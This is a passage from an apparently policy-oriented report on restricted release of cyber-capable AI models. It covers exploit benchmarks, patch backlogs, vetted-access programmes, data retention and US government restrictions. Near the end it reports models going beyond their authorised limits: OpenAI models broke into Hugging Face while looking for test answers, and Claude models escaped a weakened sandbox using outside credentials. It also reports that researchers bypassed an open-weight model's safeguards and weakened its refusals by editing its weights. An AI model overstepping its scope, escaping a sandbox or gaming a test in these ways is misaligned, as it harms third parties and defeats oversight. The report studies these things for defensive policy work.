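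The estimate from the cyber index is different. If Barry counted the six-to-seven-month lag back from GLM-5.3's release, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 would then have matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but not on the combined tests. One possible reason is that Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score at launch, had prepared the model for that kind of task.

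Kimi K3 was also uneven in that it completed a simulated network attack but didn't run its own instructions through any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. The network had no defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. An evaluator would have stopped the third clock based on the network test alone, but not based on ExploitBench alone.

By November, another open-weight model was close to a restricted one on simulated company networks. Vals AI found that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, reached about 81% of the goals, and a DeepSeek model reached 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's reached 21. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek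 and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. An attacker could therefore make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

A test by the Israeli firm A Security looks even better for open-weight models, but it is less relevant to a restricted model's lead because it included no Anthropic models and apparently no restricted ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws the firm had planted in web applications, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so DeepSeek found about one more per application than the other two.

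### When attackers catch up

An open-weight model makes it easier for attackers to catch up because they don't have to get past a developer's checks. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, and it could still do most of its normal tasks.

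*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit a current browser. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's source code before users receive them. The model worked out the underlying flaws from these fixes and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The computation cost about $1,000.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each time, it also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's sandbox. The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000. GLM-5.3 had therefore become useful for serious attacks on some widely used software. Mythos Preview didn't attempt the same task,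 so the experiment doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it.

Attackers may not need a model that matches Mythos Preview. joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, so a weaker model that helps with many tasks could matter more. An attacker could use GLM-5.2 to manage several break-ins at once, even if the model can't write a browser exploit. If this is right, harm from AI could rise well before the fourth clock stops.

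In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, people began to speak of a "Black October". Lambert became less confident but largely kept his view that open-weight models speed up existing risks without causing a sudden break. He notes that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still needs to get people to visit a page that contains it.

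The October disclosures are weak evidence about attackers, because defenders also find and disclose flaws. Reported break-ins are only slightly stronger evidence unless investigators can identify the model used. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with a developer, so the first confirmed case may come months after the first actual one. A confirmed case would therefore give only the latest date by which the fourth clock must have stopped.

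### How Anthropic's forecast stands in December

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. By December, that period had only just begun.

Whether the forecast was too slow depends on what "widely available" means. Fable 5 went on sale 18 days later, but it blocked exploit work. Cheng and colleagues were writing about exploits becoming easier to develop, so Fable 5 probably shouldn't count as widely available.

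GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. Its weights came out about 14 weeks after the forecast, roughly half the minimum time Anthropic had expected. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", so by Anthropic's own account they arrived sooner than it had forecast.

The cyber index is less conclusive, since it seems to place GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. A lag of 6 to 7 months from April would have ended in October or November, while the estimated 11-month lag would end in March, still within Anthropic's range. The forecast probably overestimated the lag for exploits like those in ExploitBench, but it could still be right for security work as a whole. Running Mythos Preview and the newest open-weight models on the same simulated networks, with the same budget, would help settle the question.

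## Judging whether a restriction is justified

A long lead doesn't justify a restriction by itself. If defenders fix nothing while they are ahead, attackers get the same targets a few months later. The argument for a restricted tier combines four claims:

1. The model adds attack ability beyond what anyone can already use.
2. Its lead lasts long enough to matter.
3. Vetted defenders find and fix flaws during the lead.
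4. The cost to the people left out is smaller than the harm avoided.

A restriction is justified only if all four conditions hold. If attackers can already get an equally good model, the restriction withholds nothing from them. If the lead is too short, or defenders don't use it, the restriction delays attacks without preventing them. Even a restriction that prevents attacks can still do more harm than good.

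### What the model adds to an attacker's abilities

A restricted model should be compared with the best model an attacker can use, which may be an open-weight model or a rival's public one. In April, there was strong evidence that Mythos Preview would add to what attackers could already do in writing exploits. Willison quotes Anthropic's figures for the Firefox 147 flaws. Opus 4.6 almost always failed to exploit them, while Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and got partway to one in another 29 attempts. ExploitBench later showed a similar lead. Cheng and colleagues name exploit development as one of the main reasons for the limited release, so exploit tests are the right ones for judging that decision.

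The evidence is weaker for finding flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying Mythos was no better at finding flaws than other models. That was probably too strong, since Mythos Preview beat the later Opus 4.8 by 15 points on an OSS-Fuzz test, although Anthropic ran the test itself.

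This part of the argument also stops applying once public models catch up. After GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, withholding Mythos Preview could do little to stop attackers from doing that kind of exploit work. The case for restricting Mythos 5.2 has to rest on what it adds beyond GLM-5.3 and other models that anyone can download.

### What the developers' own rules require

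OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has two levels for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

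OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. GPT-6 Astra is also Critical, but OpenAI sells it to the public with stricter refusals. A Critical rating requires strong safeguards, but it therefore doesn't by itself determine who can use the model.

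Both definitions describe what a model can do, regardless of which other models are available. A model could remain Critical even after the release of an equally capable open-weight model, when restricting it would achieve much less. The levels also don't account for whether defenders are fixing flaws or how much the restriction harms other users.

A footnote in Anthropic's system card states that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its risk assessment. In the published discussion, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, while the system card dealt with cybersecurity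 separately.

A voluntary restriction can still be a good choice, but outsiders can't check it against a published threshold or easily predict when it will end. On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it would release one generally once it had developed such safeguards. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Its condition was about safeguards, so the release didn't have to wait for defenders to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

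### Why the value of a lead depends on repair speed

Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws at a steady rate over 60 days, and each flaw takes 45 days to fix. By day 60, only the 250 flaws found in the first 15 days have fixes. If attackers get an equally good model that day, they can still look for the other 750, the last of which won't be fixed until day 105.

The table shows the same calculation for other repair times and longer leads. If protecting users takes *r* days from the discovery of a flaw, the number of flaws closed by day *L* is 1,000 × (*L* − *r*) / 60, limited to between 0 and 1,000.

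| Days from discovery to protection | Closed by day 60 | Closed by day 105 | Closed by day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 767 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 135 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

With a lead of 60 days, defenders close most of the flaws if repairs take two weeks and none if they take three months.

A fix also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic describes the software industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. The 45 days give users time to update. If they need all 45 days, a flaw that takes 45 days to fix belongs in the table's 90-day row.

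Those 45 days can be dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites an Anthropic report that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes security researcher Himanshu Anand as saying that AI can do this in 30 minutes and that the 90-day window now protects nobody.

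Anand's conclusion is too strong for flaws that only the finder and the maintainers know about. But his point about speed means that finding more flaws can sometimes increase the danger, because a published fix reveals the flaw and makes it easy to exploit on any machine that hasn't been updated. A lead is therefore most useful if it lasts until users have installed the fixes.

The example also assumes that maintainers can work on any number of flaws at once. If they could fix only five a day in total, they would fix at most 300 by day 60 and need 200 days to fix all 1,000. A model that found the flaws twice as fast would make the queue grow more than twice as fast without protecting anyone sooner.

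### How many flaws have fixes

Anthropic's searches of open-source software look more like this second case. The table combines counts from its public dashboard and its ledger, which lists some of the findings individually.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | not given | 5,087 |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
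| Marked as fixed in the ledger | not given | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic knew of fixes for 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November. Between those dates, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of fixes by about three. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and maintainers won't act on others.

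The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he used the ledger to argue that Anthropic's programme had led to only 15 more fixes in two months, while the dashboard shows 208 more over the same period. The ledger includes a flaw's details only once its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference. The dashboard is probably closer to the true number, but the backlog grew quickly by either count.

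In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many flaws were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers had released fixes without announcing them, and the people doing the repairs already had too much work. Some of them had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon.

The September count tests that expectation. By 20 August, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes counted in September were for those flaws, only 26% of them had a known fix. Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Still, the 90-day window explains only a small part of the backlog.

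Anthropic also stated in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average. At the time, 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported had been fixed. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out every flaw still unfixed and makes repairs look faster than they are.

Companies that fix their own code have done better than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview and fixed them all. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The Glasswing partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, but Anthropic gave no total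 for fixes.

OpenAI's figures are larger but harder to interpret. In June, it reported that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. A finding isn't necessarily a confirmed vulnerability, and calculating a repair rate would require the total number of findings.

In Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak for open-source projects, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test the repair. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, an Engadget article, reports that they worked with 19 projects in the first week and raised 51 issues, of which 19 (37%) already had fixes, compared with 6% for Anthropic in May. The sample is small and the projects had agreed to take part, but the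 help with repairs plausibly explains much of the difference.

A serious flaw can take a long time to repair even with such help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Maintainers wrote the fixes, while companies including Cloudflare prepared other protections before the flaws became public, which can help users who are slow to update.

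Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted just under five months on ExploitBench. By the end of that period, large companies had probably fixed many serious flaws in their own products, but most of the flaws reported in open-source software still had no known fix. There is therefore much better evidence that vetted defenders used the lead well for companies' own code than for the volunteer projects their products often depend on.

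### Weighing the cost against the harm avoided

Willison was among those without access in April, but he still considered the restriction reasonable. He thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was worth the delay. Several experienced security people had recently warned about how good AI had become at finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg of curl, for example, was spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good. Willison had already begun to think that the problem might justify a huge investment of time and money, and Glasswing offered both.

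His argument doesn't depend on Mythos Preview being unique. If all the leading models were improving quickly, attackers would soon have similar tools, and defenders would need to start early. But this supports giving defenders money and early access more than it supports a long restriction.

Nobody has measured the harm that the restriction prevented, because that would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a restriction costs 200,000 programmers $100 each in lost work, or $20 million in total. If a general release would raise the chance of a $2 billion attack by one percentage point, the expected harm is also $20 million. The restriction would be worthwhile if the true increase were two points but too expensive if it were half a point, and no existing test can distinguish between the two.

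The cost of the restriction is easier to estimate. It fell sharply in June because Fable 5 gave most programmers nearly the same help as the restricted model. If that cut the example's total cost by 90%, the restriction would break even at a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting only the dangerous uses is therefore much easier to justify than restricting the whole model.

VulnCheck offers some evidence that the harm avoided was small. By November, it had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, about 0.5% of those published this year, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity doubts that the flaws were very useful to attackers. However, Anthropic normally gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a successful programme would also result in few exploited flaws. Comparing these flaws with equally serious ones that other people found would help to distinguish between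 the two explanations.

Severity matters here too, because a minor flaw does little harm even if nobody fixes it. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Estimates of the harm avoided should therefore use the maintainers' ratings.

### Large firms and everyone else

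Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues that a company shouldn't decide alone who gets such tools. In an interview reported in Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, she said that defence shouldn't be reserved for "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". OpenAI was opening its vetted programme to every level of American government, including state and local offices.

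Given limited time, Anthropic's choice of partners is well justified. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple maintain software that billions of people use, so one repair can also protect a small business that never had access to the model. But such repairs don't help with flaws in a small company's own website or with a badly configured hospital network.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to criticise its rival's approach, and its own practice is closer to that approach than Baker's remarks suggest. OpenAI still decides which applicants to approve, and in November it gave GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers who already had its highest level of access. The companies differ mainly in how many defenders they admit and how quickly.

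The exclusion of volunteer maintainers is harder to defend, because many large companies rely on their code. Anthropic had already donated to open-source security groups, and in October, six months after Glasswing began, it launched a free scanner for maintainers (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The scanner uses Mythos and other Claude models to look for flaws and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Maintainers who sign up get the findings without access to the model, but they have to check them.

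More access wouldn't solve the maintainers' main problem, which is a lack of time. In March, before Glasswing, the bug-reporting company HackerOne paused a programme that paid people to find flaws in open-source software, because maintainers couldn't keep up. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to find and report flaws will probably fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond. Paying engineers to write and test fixes, as Patch the Planet does, probably helps a small project more than another source of reports.

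Small firms and independent researchers can still use the public models, which are useful for defence, as the 2,100 repairs with Opus 4.7 show. Independent researchers lose more from the restriction when their work involves exploits. They may also be best placed to check the developers' claims, so excluding them weakens the evidence for the restriction.

### Whether the restriction was marketing

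Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details of its findings. Garrity wondered whether it was an overhyped marketing campaign, since Anthropic offered little evidence at launch for the thousands of serious flaws it claimed.

Anthropic benefited from the attention, but that doesn't show that the danger wasn't real. It also gave up public sales of its best model for about two months, although a shortage of computing power could have made that loss smaller than it looked. A better test is whether outsiders could confirm the claims that justified the restriction. They largely confirmed the lead in exploit development but have not confirmed an equally large lead in finding flaws, so the charge of exaggeration is stronger for that claim.

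Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about missing details. For each flaw in the ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from a full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the description hasn't changed.

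This shows that Anthropic didn't alter the description afterwards, but not whether the flaw was serious or which model found it. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic published the hash, so it isn't independent evidence. In November, the ledger had only about a fifth as many entries as there were candidate flaws.

### Who knows about the unpatched flaws

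A restricted model gives a few companies a growing list of flaws that the public doesn't know about. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings as real, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through this process. The difference includes duplicates and flaws that others had already reported, so fewer than 4,147 confirmed flaws remained secret. But Anthropic acknowledges that many remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them all. In May, 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws were waiting to be reported.

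Such a list would let a thief skip the search and go straight to writing exploits. Releasing the model to everyone wouldn't remove this danger, since attackers could then find many of the same flaws themselves. Reporting every flaw immediately would give the maintainers a chance to act, but it would add thousands of reports to a queue they already can't clear.

Keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop others from finding it. The security company Wiz independently found both PHP flaws in OpenAI's project. Garrity found that maintainers had fixed 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. If defenders can rediscover a flaw within a few months, attackers probably can too.

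VulnCheck also seems to misread the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates show that Anthropic's models often reported one flaw several times, but they aren't evidence of how often outsiders found it.

The danger of holding unreported flaws depends on how severe they are and how long they remain unreported. Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity flaws, which is sensible when maintainers have little time. Monthly figures on the number, severity and age of confirmed but unreported flaws would let outsiders judge whether the backlog is becoming more dangerous, without showing attackers where to look.

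## How vetted access is run, and the part governments play

Anthropic filled Project Glasswing mostly by invitation. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, looking for ones where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. 9to5Mac (2026) put the new total at around 200 organisations.

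Since 6 October, small firms and independent researchers have also been able to apply for Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models. A researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply to use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's Daybreak also takes applications, and The Vanguard USA reports that thousands of security professionals take part.

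### Who may apply, and for what

The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with those OpenAI announced in August.

| Level of access | Who may apply | Main work it opens | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
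| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Exploit development, authorised attack tests | Security-trained models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |

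In November, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer and said those still waiting for GPT-6 Cyber would get it over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI also set up a separate group for authorised tests of critical infrastructure, and a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for public authorities, utilities and other teams with little money.

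Anthropic's three levels all include Mythos 5.2 and differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI gives Blue users general models and keeps the security-trained ones for Red users. Someone who bypassed the safeguards on a Defense Access account would therefore have the full ability of Mythos 5.2, while bypassing them on a Blue account would not give access to GPT-6 Cyber.

Published scores for Mythos 5.2 also need to name the level of access, since the safeguards differ between levels.

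OpenAI accepts individual researchers for both Red and Blue, while Anthropic offers them only Defense Access. A freelance researcher who develops exploits would therefore have to join or form an organisation to use Mythos for that work.

Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved customers from doing work that their access level permits. It also prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding.

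### Checks on people and accounts

Identity checks make it harder for criminals to apply under a false name. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Honest applicants lose some privacy and have to wait, although Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Even a genuine passport doesn't show what an applicant plans to do with the model.

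For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of relevant work. A testing firm can qualify with one item from a list that includes a recognised accreditation and a recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm with none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm of excellent researchers could have to wait a year unless it can get a CVE credit. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed decisions.

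Criminals could also steal an approved user's account. Many programs connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a thief could use a stolen one for a week at most. From 15 December, customers' programs will have to use short-lived credentials instead. These are safer, but some customers will have to change working software to use them.

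By default, OpenAI's API allows access to Daybreak Red only from network addresses on an approved list. A criminal therefore can't use a stolen key from their own computer, but could still use it after breaking into the customer's network. The customer has to keep the list up to date, and employees who travel may have to connect through the company's network.

Both companies also want logins that resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into typing a password. A hardware security key prevents this because its response works only for the genuine site. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have one since 1 September. Under the rules OpenAI published in May, an organisation could instead declare that its single sign-on system had phishing-resistant login. Single sign-on gives each employee one company login for many services, so the company can end a departing employee's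 access in one step.

The user limits leave fewer accounts for a thief to target and less activity for Anthropic to monitor, but they disadvantage large firms. A firm with 300 testers could give only a quarter of them Red Team Access. If it exceeded the limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces would lose access until it removed the extra users.

Many of these protections depend on customers telling the truth. For Red Team Access, for example, an organisation has to attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. This requirement probably makes honest companies more careful, but a company that planned to misuse the model could lie.

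A refusal can also damage a security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, but it can withdraw access for policy violations at its sole discretion. A firm that loses access by mistake could lose clients to a competitor before Anthropic corrects the decision.

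### Using the results without the model

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work. The risk is much lower if users get only a particular result, such as a repair. In August, Anthropic therefore made Mythos 5 available to enterprise customers through Claude Security, which now uses Mythos 5.2.

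The customer chooses a codebase, and the model scans it and lists suspected flaws, each with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The customer can work further on a fix in Claude Code, using whatever models they already have, and a person must approve every repair.

Customers can't ask Mythos for an exploit, so their engineers must do more of the checking themselves. The arrangement also relies on customers scanning only code they own, since a list of unfixed flaws in someone else's program could help an attacker.

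Security firms need additional approval before they can use Mythos for clients. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. Since the autumn it has also accepted some defensive products, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. Without these restrictions, one approved firm could pass its access on to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked.

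OpenAI similarly lets approved companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its security models into their own products and services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

### What happens to users' data

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and people can review the conversations that automated checks flag. This helps the company catch misuse that is spread over several conversations, each of which looks harmless.

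A security team's conversations can be very sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the policy angered some business customers who didn't want an AI company to keep or inspect their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that governments could see data kept for safety monitoring.

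OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention, which means it generally doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing a request. Its automated checks for these customers used to evaluate each interaction separately, so they could miss a pattern that developed over several. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes the company's Private Safety Processing, which addresses this by analysing related interactions together.

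Daybreak customers with zero data retention now generally have to use this system. Software checks encrypted logs that stay in the customer's own storage for 30 days. If it finds something suspicious, OpenAI's staff receive a signal with the type of activity but can't see the conversation.

A record of the conversation therefore exists for 30 days under either system, and the main difference is who holds it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert.

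Being able to read conversations matters most when an alert is wrong. If 10 of 5,000 users were misusing a model, and the software flagged nine of them along with 1% of the honest users, about 50 of the roughly 59 alerts would be false. Anthropic's reviewers could clear many of the honest users by reading their conversations. OpenAI's staff would have only the signal unless the customer chose to share more.

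An honest customer would have good reason to share the evidence, but a dishonest one could refuse or leave out the worst parts. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given little detail about how it would handle false positives.

The difference between the companies may not last, because Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated checks on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

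### Keeping a restricted model to its authorised targets

Vetting users doesn't stop a model from attacking the wrong system on its own. If the model breaks into another company's server during a penetration test because that makes the task easier, the customer may be responsible for a real attack that nobody intended. A restricted model is more dangerous here than a public one because it is better at breaking in and less likely to refuse.

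In the summer of 2026, several developers reported that models had gone beyond the limits of security tests. In one case, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to ExploitGym.

OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot in response. The model gets an authorised target, but the test environment also contains services that are deliberately easy to attack, such as a store of software packages. Without extra instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left these out-of-scope services alone in 94.49% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%. With the prompt OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber left them alone in every test, ETV Bharat reports.

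The rate of violations therefore fell from about 55 per 1,000 tests to fewer than one. If the tests are independent, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have about a 94% chance of at least one violation in 50 tests, and GPT-6 Cyber about a 3% chance. Over 1,000 tests, GPT-6 Cyber's chance would rise to about 50%, which matters for a programme with thousands of users, whose agents may run for hours.

The perfect score with the prompt doesn't rule out violations. A rate of 99.93% implies at least about 1,300 tests. If OpenAI ran about as many with the prompt, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.2%.

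According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, which also inspired the honeypot test. The model may therefore have learned to avoid this kind of shortcut without becoming equally reliable in unfamiliar situations. A test by outsiders, with shortcuts that don't resemble the incident, would be better evidence.

Anthropic's results show a similar improvement on a different test. The company gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

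These figures can't rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. In Anthropic's test, a model that stays inside the sandbox usually fails the task, which probably makes models more likely to try to escape. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real work.

Customers can reduce the danger themselves. OpenAI advises them to run the model in an isolated environment and to specify which systems and actions it may use. Its Codex app also has a mode that reviews actions requiring extra permissions before the model takes them. These precautions take time to set up and can interrupt the work, but they don't rely on the model to recognise the limits of its task.

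### The US government steps in

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June, after objections from him and the technology industry reportedly delayed a signing expected in May. The order created a framework for the federal government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation was voluntary, and the framework was still incomplete in late June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

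The government soon went beyond a voluntary review. On 12 June, it issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate American users from the rest.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Only about 20 customers could use it at first, and the Trump administration had approved each of them. Hours later, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Fable 5 remained offline.

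Mythos came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could check a small group of Mythos users, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone who paid. Restoring Mythos first made sense if officials doubted that Fable's safeguards would hold.

Officials worried that criminals or hostile states could use such models to attack critical computer networks. Their concern began with Anthropic's warning in April about how good Mythos was at finding flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington he had created "a cyber weapon". Sacks thought the warning had alarmed people but was partly true.

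Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry believed the action against Anthropic had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. He argued that the directive would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

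Fable's safeguards hold the model to about the level of Opus 4.8 on security tests, so his criticism is convincing if they work but weaker if someone can get round them. The dispute therefore depends largely on how hard the safeguards are to break, which can't be determined by comparing public models with their safeguards on.

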